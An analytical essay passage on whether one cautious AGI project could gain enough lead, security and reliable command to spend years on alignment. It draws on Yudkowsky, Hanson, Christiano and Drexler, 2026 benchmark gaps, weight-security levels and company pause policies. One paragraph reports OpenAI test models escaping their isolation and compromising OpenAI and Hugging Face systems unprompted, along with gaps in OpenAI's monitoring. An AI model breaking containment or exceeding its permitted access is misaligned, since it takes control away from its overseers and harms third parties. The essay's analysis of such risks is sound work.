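Yudkowsky added a level above "excellent" resources, called "unrealistic". At this level, a single worldwide project has far more researchers and computing power than anyone else, and something stops others from racing it. The project can choose the more understandable design whenever there is a choice, and spend ten or more extra years on alignment. It doesn't answer to Trump, Putin or the United Nations Security Council.

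Yudkowsky thought a wiser civilisation would do this, but that nobody should try to arrange it on Earth. He expected that an attempt would probably produce a large government project without the caution that made the idea attractive, and the careful projects would then have an even more dangerous competitor. If the government project aligned its AGI, its leaders might use it to create suffering on an enormous scale. In 2021 he still expected that frightening the public about AI would lead people to trust a government project, which he considered much more hopeless than DeepMind and harder to improve.

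lc, who has friends who find security flaws for a military contractor, gave a practical reason to agree. Yudkowsky had guessed that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, could match Facebook's AI laboratory if it started work straight away. lc thought the NSA was good at jobs like breaking into a particular brand of router, because even a manager with no technical knowledge can see whether the job is done. In AI research, an employee could present aimless work as a breakthrough and the managers might never know.

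Yudkowsky's objection is weaker if a government project is going to happen anyway, because his advice not to create one doesn't help the people who have to run it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) starts from a scenario in which the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, and proposes four priorities and seven safety features to reduce the risks.

### Where the requirements conflict

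An adequate project has to keep out major governments' spies, and other governments have the most experience of doing that. But a state that provides guards, clearances and intelligence about foreign attacks can also replace the project's leaders. Yudkowsky recognised this problem at the excellent level, where he couldn't see how to get military-grade security without ending up with worse commanders. He imagined that the government of Iceland might suddenly understand the danger and protect a project, but thought that even trying to arrange this would probably make things worse.

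A private company could try to reach the adequate level without state protection, but it would have to defend itself against a very capable enemy while its own government left it alone. Centralising the work under a government might not solve the security problem either. Forethought concluded that a single Western project would have fewer systems to protect but not necessarily fewer components for spies to attack, and that it might provoke larger attacks sooner.

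The project faces a similar difficulty internally. If the technical leaders can erase the disks whenever they think the board is being reckless, a reckless board can't release the AGI. But a sensible board would also struggle to stop reckless technical leaders, who could threaten to destroy the project. Two months before Yudkowsky wrote his list, OpenAI's founders had refused to give Musk control because they doubted that good intentions would last under that much power. Yudkowsky's answer is to ensure that everyone in command understands the danger, which works only as long as they agree about it.

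Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, an objection Wei Dai raised to the Singularity Institute's plan. In the November 2017 dialogue, Yudkowsky praised the custom in computer security of gathering to try to break a new idea. An adequate AGI project could do this only with the few people allowed to know the idea. CronoDAS, commenting on the six requirements, said that each extra person who understands a project is another who can warn against doing something stupid. Each is also another possible leak, and Yudkowsky thought one leak could be fatal.

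MIRI tried out part of this arrangement itself. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares announced that most of its results would stay private unless someone specifically decided to release them. Researchers had been holding back from ideas that might also make AI more powerful, and they reported thinking more freely when their work was private. Soares accepted that outside collaborators would lose out. He was willing to share the work early with a project that was committed to the common good, had an adequate security mindset and was strongly interested in this kind of research.

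Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment with secrecy was useful because it would show other researchers what such a policy led to. Two years later Soares wrote that the main project had largely failed and that he wasn't sure why. It's hard to say how much secrecy contributed, and outsiders couldn't help much with the diagnosis because they hadn't seen most of the work. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone was still asking for a list of MIRI's outputs and their costs so that donors could judge whether to support it.

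Daniel Kokotajlo changed his mind about secrecy. He had thought openness would start a race, but in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* he argued that companies were already racing about as hard as they could. If a project hides its AGI, only a few dozen people may be responsible for making sure it is safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which of their warnings to believe. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress, which was supposed to supervise it, but not from Soviet spies.

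He proposed a compromise in which a company guards the AI's weights, the numbers that make the system work, but publishes what its best systems can do and why it thinks they are safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers could test the models under close monitoring, which he estimated would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into checking them. This compromise would solve much of the secrecy problem if thieves needed the weights to do harm. It would be far too risky under Yudkowsky's assumption that ideas alone cut a rival's work by 90%, because the company can't argue convincingly that a system is safe without explaining how it works.

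Bensinger thought an adequate project should announce itself so that researchers and donors could all support it. Those researchers and donors would need some reason to believe the announcement. The project could show them its contracts and describe its guards, but it couldn't show them the alignment work, which matters most.

Yudkowsky called the difficulty of acquiring an alignment mindset "the real killer", because he knew of no clear instructions for developing one without relying on particular people. People who lack the mindset may also fail to recognise it in others. He took this idea from the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who had noticed that executives with poor taste in design can't tell which designers are good and end up hiring someone who is good at acting like Steve Jobs. Similarly, a government or billionaire who wants a safe AGI may choose a leader who talks solemnly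 about risk but has no idea how to reduce it, in which case funding another project only adds a well-funded competitor.

The dialogue illustrates this with Mr Topaz, who has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. When an investor worries that someone might trick the drones into handing over money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to do that. He pictures the system working as he intends instead of looking for ways it might fail. The investor suggests giving him a security adviser, but an adviser would have to win an argument every time safety required giving something up. Yudkowsky thought the security expert would have to be at least a co-founder the other founders trusted completely.

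The dialogue cites website password rules as evidence that this ability is rare. Many sites require capital letters and punctuation, so people choose "Password1!" instead of a long phrase that is harder to guess. These rules show that many rich companies never listened to an expert. They are weaker evidence that the companies couldn't have found one, since most lose little by getting password rules wrong.

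Yudkowsky wrote that creating an AGI project with an adequate alignment mindset essentially required trusting either himself or Soares. He wouldn't completely rule out a project under Paul Christiano, the only other person he had seen try to work out a full account of how to align an AGI. However, he thought Christiano's approach would require far too many resources. He wanted to look for more people among brilliant young computer security researchers.

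An outsider has no good way to check this judgement. Anyone who accepts that ordinary people can't recognise the ability should also doubt their own impression that Yudkowsky has it. A track record in computer security provides partial evidence, because even billionaires without the ability can check whether someone has repeatedly found real flaws in other people's systems. But that record doesn't show whether the person can align an AGI, which nobody has done.

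The standard also gives the chosen person almost unlimited influence over the project, so a mistake in choosing would be very hard to correct. Even choosing one of the people Yudkowsky trusted most might not have been enough. By the time MIRI published the six requirements in 2022, he and Soares had stopped focusing on alignment research because they knew of no new direction promising enough to lead.

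## Whether one project could get far enough ahead

Yudkowsky wanted a careful project to be two years ahead of everyone else, but half of the Cold War technology leads that Bostrom collected were shorter than that. Whether an AI project could get a longer lead depends on how much each success helps it achieve the next, and on how quickly other groups can copy its work. Researchers were debating both questions long before any company had an AI that others would want to copy.

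### The 2008 debate on local takeoff

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated local takeoff with Yudkowsky in blog posts in late 2008. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and reveal them only once its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, only three bursts of mutual improvement in human history were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

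The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of the industry and was building tools to make itself more productive, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that traveling to the future to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

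Yudkowsky thought AI would be more like the arrival of the human brain than like better office equipment. He put most weight on how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. A better computer mouse helps its inventor design the next mouse slightly faster, but an AI that is better at AI research might do the whole job of designing its successor. Hanson didn't see why an AI would build on its past successes any more effectively than a human team with good tools.

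Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more about what makes one competitor get far ahead of the rest. In Hanson's list, a lead grows when competitors have very unequal resources, when a few crucial design choices decide quality, and when winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks when information leaks or competitors share standards, and having more competitors also tends to bring the second best closer to the best. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it.

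Hanson believed that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier leaps mainly because information leaked more easily. He concluded that anyone worried about a single winner should favor whatever narrows the leader's advantage, including leaks. Yudkowsky's six requirements call for fewer leaks, because he thought leaks would help careless projects build something fatal.

The AI that companies went on to build partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual process like the Industrial Revolution, in which various people build on each other's inventions and gears lead to steam engines, then railways. The industry has developed roughly that way. But Yudkowsky was closer to right about how much a general method could achieve, and he later conceded that AI in the 2010s had scaled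 and generalised even faster than he had argued to Hanson. His firmest prediction of a sudden takeoff was for AI well above the level of von Neumann, so today's close competition between several companies doesn't refute it.

### Christiano's case for needing no lead

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued that takeoff would probably be gradual. It is usually easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something, so somebody would build a slightly worse AGI first. That weaker system would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the real AGI would. The owner of the first real AGI would therefore face rivals with AI nearly as strong.

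Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. He expected AI to change the world earlier in a slow takeoff than in a sudden one, because weaker systems would already be speeding everything up. His view weakens the assumption that one project would have ample time, as well as the assumption that it would have a large lead.

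A slightly worse version of a technology can be much less useful. An aircraft with 5% too little lift stays on the ground. AI research may have a similar threshold when AI can run the entire research process without people, and the first project to cross it might still get far ahead. AI has become a huge business well before AGI, as one would expect if Christiano is right. But the world economy has not doubled in any four-year period, so by his definition takeoff hasn't started, and its speed is still unknown.

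If no project will have a long lead, careful developers can't spend years on work that careless ones skip without being overtaken. In essays from 2016 and 2017, Christiano therefore wanted alignment methods to be competitive, meaning that an aligned system should cost about as much to build and run as an unaligned one and be about as useful. Researchers often call the extra cost of building and running an aligned system the alignment tax.

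Suppose a careless project needs 24 months to build an AGI. If alignment adds 10% to that time, a careful project needs 26.4 months and can win with a lead of about two and a half months. If alignment adds 50%, which was Yudkowsky's minimum for a project of this length, it needs 36 months and a lead of a year. A method that triples the price of every answer will also send customers to a less careful company, even if it causes no delay.

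If an alignment method required developers to give up little, most could adopt it, and a law requiring it would meet less resistance. If a few refused, aligned AIs would still control most of the money and computing power and could help hold the unaligned ones in check. Christiano's approach therefore depends on most developers being careful rather than on a single careful project, which makes it a plan for a world where one unaligned AI can't do catastrophic damage by itself.

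Nobody has yet shown that any method, competitive or not, can align an AI far more capable than people. Competitiveness is therefore best understood as a research goal, and it is an alternative to a large lead only if researchers achieve it.

### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) whether there would be a first AGI at all. He pointed out that AI research is a collection of tasks, which developers could automate one at a time, for example by using separate systems to propose designs, write code and test the results. Better tools would speed up work on the next tools, so the process could improve itself without any single AI rewriting itself.

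Drexler called the end point comprehensive AI services. Together, the services could do any task, including developing new services. One of his examples was a system that might translate better than any person and use extensive knowledge of the world, but have no plans beyond the text it was given.

In this picture, a self-improving agent adds little, because people can already get what they want from the services. If somebody builds one anyway, the world already has superintelligent tools, some of which can help contain it. Drexler also thought the model left room for competition and for systems that check one another. He didn't think it was safe by default, because the same services could help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build.

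If Drexler was right, a project couldn't decide everyone's future by being the first to build one very capable system. But even if many systems shared the technical work, one company could own the systems that design, code and test, and let no one else use them.

The industry has also moved towards general agents. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, rates each one on a mixture of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and many of the tests require the model to carry out a long task by itself. Drexler thought AGI agents offered "no compelling value" over services, but customers seem to disagree, or at least to find it convenient to use one model for everything.

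### How the field lost its single leader

At the beginning of 2015, a planner who wanted one careful project could still hope that it would be DeepMind. OpenAI's founding that December gave DeepMind a well-funded rival. By 2017, MIRI counted three leading groups with AGI as their stated goal: DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory. MIRI also reasoned that if AGI came soon, few important new groups would have time to form first. Several of today's strongest competitors did not exist in 2017, including Anthropic and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

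Open publication made it much easier for newcomers to catch up. In June 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most leading language models since. OpenAI based its GPT models on it. Google could have been years ahead in language models if it had both recognised the transformer's value and kept it secret.

Evidence from 2020 showed competitors that they could improve such designs by scaling them up. OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for language models in January, and GPT-3 followed in May. It was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but used much the same design, and it could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples. In the terms of Hanson's list, success depended less on a few crucial choices that a secretive team could guard and more on resources. This excluded small groups, such as the one the Singularity Institute had imagined, but any sufficiently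 rich company could follow.

Anthropic, founded in 2021, showed that a group could leave the leading project, start again elsewhere and catch up. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 brought far more money into the field.

Chinese companies were close behind by the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis, an AI and chip research firm, compared models on four tests, with the best result of the period set to 100. DeepSeek's V3, released in December, scored 94.1, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, scored 95.5. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons through problems at length before answering. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts R1 130 days behind the first closed model with an equal score. OpenAI had published little about how it trained its own reasoning models, so keeping the method secret gave it a lead of about four months.

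I think one project stopped having a realistic chance of getting far ahead sometime between 2020 and early 2023. In 2017, DeepMind might still have gained a long lead by publishing less, as Yudkowsky hoped. After GPT-3, DeepMind's rivals knew that scaling worked, and after ChatGPT they had the money to do it. Three Western companies could in principle agree to slow down together, but strong open-weight models in 2025 made the change much harder to reverse, because nobody can recall weights that people all over the world have downloaded.

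### How far apart competitors were in late 2026

The lead among AI companies now changes within weeks. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's best model had 50. The next day Google took the lead with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that by 18 November Google had a model with 61 points but was third again, behind new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

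Which model leads also depends on the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models in Raschka's 3 December comparison. A week earlier, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues had ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as biology, finance and chip design, though they thought it was bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

A lead in points can be converted into months using an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. The index combines many tests, and its best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best Anthropic and OpenAI models scored 169 points and Google's best scored 166. At 14 points a year, Google was about 2.6 months behind.

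Open-weight models matter because anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. Raschka compares each one with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

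Open-weight models are further behind on other measurements. On Epoch AI's index, they have been four months behind on average since January 2026. When Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October and based most of its index on private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, sometimes without meaning to, so public scores may overstate the abilities of the models that are behind.

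The gap also looks larger in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives the Chinese model GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between the closed models GPT-5.4 (157, released in March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171, although some scores rest on only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the previous GLM model four to seven months behind and thought the gap had narrowed from an earlier range of six to ten months.

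### A year of alignment work on a three-month lead

Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops on 1 January to spend a year on alignment. If the rival keeps going at the same speed, it catches up at the start of April and ends the year nine months past the point where the careful company stopped. At Epoch AI's rate, nine months of progress adds 10.5 points, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

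The same subtraction works for the other gaps. The last column shows how much of the year's work would remain when the rival caught up.

| Who is ahead of whom | Source | Lead | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI over Google, October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | 2.6 months | 9.4 months |
| Closed models over the best open-weight one, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months | 9 months |
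| Closed over open-weight models, 2026 average | Epoch AI | 4 months | 8 months |
| Closed models over the best American open-weight one, December 2026 | Raschka | 6 months | 6 months |
| Closed over open-weight models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months | 5–6 months |

A year is also optimistic. If the project needed Yudkowsky's two years, it would still have 21 months of work left when a rival three months behind caught up.

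If the careful company stopped well before AI became dangerous, the worst result of a nine-month shortfall would be losing its lead. The shortfall matters most if the company stops because it has built a system that could destroy the world in the wrong hands. Its rival would then have an equally dangerous system for most of the year, and stronger ones by the end of it.

The company could avoid this if most of the alignment work were already done, so planners needed ample time as well as a lead. In 2017 MIRI thought alignment might need "a major multi-year investment of research effort" soon, and that this might be nearly enough. There has been time for such an effort since then, but MIRI's own main project had largely failed by 2020, and nobody else has since found a method that would let a company skip the final year. Hassabis's October forecast of AGI in two to three years would leave time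 for one more such effort, which would have to begin immediately and succeed.

Progress has sped up too. On Epoch AI's index, models without long reasoning improved by 6 points a year, while the reasoning models that replaced them as the most capable models improved by 14. At the faster rate, a rival closes the same gap in ability in less than half the time.

A three-month lead could be enough if alignment took less than three months, as it might with the competitive methods Christiano wanted. If alignment took a year, the leader would need its rivals to stop for the other nine months, and would then be relying on an agreement instead of its lead.

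### Reasons the real lead could be larger

Every figure in the table comes from models that outsiders can test. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. Google, for example, went more than seven months without a new large closed model, then jumped 23 points in one release, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A ranking of public models the day before that release would have made Google look much weaker than it was.

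Secret progress adds to a lead only if the leader has more of it than its rivals. If the leader has a hidden model six months ahead of anything it sells, and the second company has one five months ahead of its own products, the hidden models add one month to the lead. A company with a three-month public lead would need nine months more hidden progress than any rival to finish a year of alignment work before the others caught up. No public evidence rules this out, but the company would have to pay for its data centres while keeping its best products off the market.

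AI that does research could help a careful leader more. Suppose such systems make research four times faster, and the leader gets them three months before anyone else. If it spends those three months entirely on alignment, it can do alignment research that would have taken a year at the old speed.

A three-month lead leaves time for a year's worth of alignment research only if AI speeds up that research as much as other AI research. If people have to check each result and can work only twice as fast with AI's help, the year's work takes six months, and the rival has similar systems after three. The leader also has to rely on research by AIs that it hasn't yet aligned. Its lead is still only three calendar months, because the rival's research speeds up too once it has similar systems.

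Mantell and Stewart describe a test of how close this is. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, with about as much context as a new employee would get. The models did best at well-defined coding and data analysis. None could reliably meet Epoch's standards, and they fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, which an independent AI researcher would need to do well. But this is one result from a small organisation, and it may not stay true for long. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win a long and difficult strategy game to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

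The distribution of computing power is the best evidence that some competitors might fall well behind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. In September, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as its American competitor Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

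In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how many chips were running in one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images and used the count to work out how much power the buildings could use. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

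This difference in chips could matter more when companies use them to run thousands of AI researchers. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls. But the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the best closed models, so a large advantage in chips has not produced an equally large lead in released models.

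The chips are also concentrated by country, and several American companies share most of them. These companies are each other's closest rivals, so an American lead over China doesn't give any of them time to stop. A project that combined their computing power could use that lead, but the government would probably have to force the merger, and Yudkowsky expected a government project to lack the caution needed to use the lead well. Even if the project were cautious, a Chinese rival nine months behind would catch up three months before the year of alignment work was finished.

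## Whether the project could keep its secrets and its caution

A lead of a few months helps only if rivals can't steal the leader's work and the people in charge use the time for safety. The planners pictured an airgapped server room, guards with security clearances, and commanders whose order to stop would be obeyed. The companies that have come closest to AGI instead sell products over the internet. More than a billion people now use AI, and several groups outside management have overruled these companies' decisions.

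### How well companies guard their models

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined how to prevent weights from being stolen. They identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author of the study. They also defined five security levels (SL).

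| Level | Attackers a company at this level should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on an ordinary operation |
| SL5 | Leading state hackers on a top-priority operation |

Yudkowsky's "adequate" level of security, meant to hold off major governments, is roughly SL4. His "excellent" level is closer to SL5, and security specialists were still drafting a first standard for SL5 in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes attackers at that level as having expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

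*Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, pointed out that laboratories don't announce which security level they have reached, then gave the speaker's own estimate. It added that some researchers still kept model weights on their own laptops, although this was becoming less common.

Anthropic has been unusually open about how far its promises fall short of its own advice. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 security once AI can replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic itself promises to maintain a less demanding standard, ASL-3, and to fund "moonshot" research into stronger security.

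In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers it was then guarding against mostly didn't depend on theft. That may have been reasonable for the models of the time, but a project with an AGI would have to defend against insiders. Anthropic also hasn't promised to keep out a determined government, though its security may be better than it has promised.

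Having customers makes it harder for a project to keep its secrets. A company with millions of users has to run many copies of its best model in data centres connected to the internet, some of which belong to other companies, so it can't keep the model in one guarded room. Its customers can also train a rival model on the model's answers, a technique called distillation, without access to the weights. A project that sold nothing would avoid these problems, but it would need someone else to pay for its computers.

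### What leaks, and what gets out by itself

Good security doesn't protect a model if the company hands out copies of it. In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Within another week, a programmer had a version running on a laptop.

Meta's restrictions on LLaMA lasted about a week before the model leaked. Outsiders already had the files, so the leak didn't require a break-in at Meta. It did little obvious harm, and in July 2023 Meta released the next version to almost anyone who wanted it. Yudkowsky's careful project would have to guard its AGI for much longer, at least a year.

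Ideas are harder to guard than model weights. RAND later extended its framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. A company can keep its weights in a few places and monitor them, but its insights are spread across its code, documents, messages and employees' memories. The OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic took years of experience with them without stealing anything.

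Secrecy has already conflicted with internal checks at Anthropic, whose policy requires it to show its complete reports on catastrophic risk to at least 200 employees. All staff with ordinary clearance could read them until July 2026, when Anthropic reduced the number of readers because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

By 2026 companies also had to contain their own models. That summer, OpenAI tested some models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, then systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

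The breach exposed gaps in how OpenAI supervised its research. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left out some training and testing in which models could use tools. It had also let research systems share potentially vulnerable services, which it began removing only after the breach.

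OpenAI has since moved closer to the airgapped ideal. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the rules OpenAI published in November. The company now trains its models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also watches for models that reach the internet anyway, which suggests that the separation is not fully physical. Once a model passes its tests, OpenAI puts it online for customers.

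### The board that could not make its decision hold

A cautious project needs someone who can stop it. OpenAI's nonprofit board seemed to have this power in 2023, because it controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Three days later, Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

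The dismissal may not have been about safety. According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's later review, it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the episode as a failed attempt to halt a dangerous AI.

It does show what might happen if a board ordered staff to abandon a dangerous training run and the staff disagreed. OpenAI's directors could have closed the company, but most of its researchers could have resumed similar work at Microsoft. Employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Yudkowsky wanted everyone in command to understand the danger, but this evidence suggests that much of the staff would have to understand it too, along with any investor able to hire them all.

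### When the government overruled a company

In 2026 the US government found that it could control important decisions at an AI company without the nationalisation that Bostrom had expected.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Earlier that month, a presidential order had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any intention to license them. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

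In that case the government restricted AI more than the company had. In their other dispute, Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on its AI, Claude, and sought assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills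 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is an awkward precedent for plans that rely on a project's operators having that kind of influence over the first AGI. A government that objects to a supplier's influence over a chatbot is unlikely to leave private operators in charge of an AGI that could disarm the state.

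Neither action took over Anthropic's research, and a government could use such powers to restrain a reckless company. But a cautious company can't guarantee that its limits will survive. Yudkowsky's "excellent" level of trustworthy command rules out such interference, and no American company in 2026 could honestly claim to have reached it.

### What companies promise about pausing

Anthropic's original policy, published in September 2023, set out the protections the company needed at each level of AI ability. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the policy as including a commitment to pause development. Anthropic gave up that general commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

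Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply to what it calls a highly capable model. This is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that would be a likely cause of AI progress running at twice its normal speed. Once Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, its promises depend on its competitors.

| Anthropic's situation | What it promises |
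|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| Competitors are close, and at least one may be careless | No delay, although it would "strongly consider" one |

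The top row is a conditional version of the plan for one careful project, in which Anthropic promises to use its lead for safety if it gets far ahead. The bottom row fits 2026 much better, because with rivals only weeks or months behind, Anthropic would struggle to show that none of them would soon catch up.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that one company's pause can make the world less safe, because the least careful developers set the pace while the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Suppose three careful companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a fourth has a 20% chance. The total risk is 22.4%. If one careful company stops, the risk falls only to 21.6%. But if it keeps going and its research reduces the careless company's risk from 20% to 19%, the total falls to 21.4%, so continuing is slightly safer.

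This depends on the company being right about its own risk. If it thinks its risk is 1% but the true figure is 20%, the total risk is 37.3%, and stopping would reduce it to 21.6%. Any company that believes it is careful can make Anthropic's argument, and the companies that most need to pause may be the most mistaken about their own risk.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee defended the rewrite of the policy but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that the earlier policy meant "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied that Anthropic staff had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any laboratory worthless.

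Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers carry on, has not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before competition had tested it. The policy has had nine versions in under three years. The chief executive and another company official propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to oversee the company. Because Anthropic can rewrite the policy this easily, the policy is closer to a statement of current intentions than to a binding commitment.

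OpenAI's rules are stricter in one respect. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised adequate safeguards before releasing any model with "High" dangerous capabilities, and also during development for any model that reached the "Critical" level. But a group of safety leaders only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

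In September, Lehane (2026) restated the promise on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that the company would slow or stop work on "systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard". He also wrote that no company could meet the challenge alone and that laboratories needed shared standards for when to stop.

### How long the pauses lasted

OpenAI had to apply its rule in August 2026. On 7 August it decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in hacking. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

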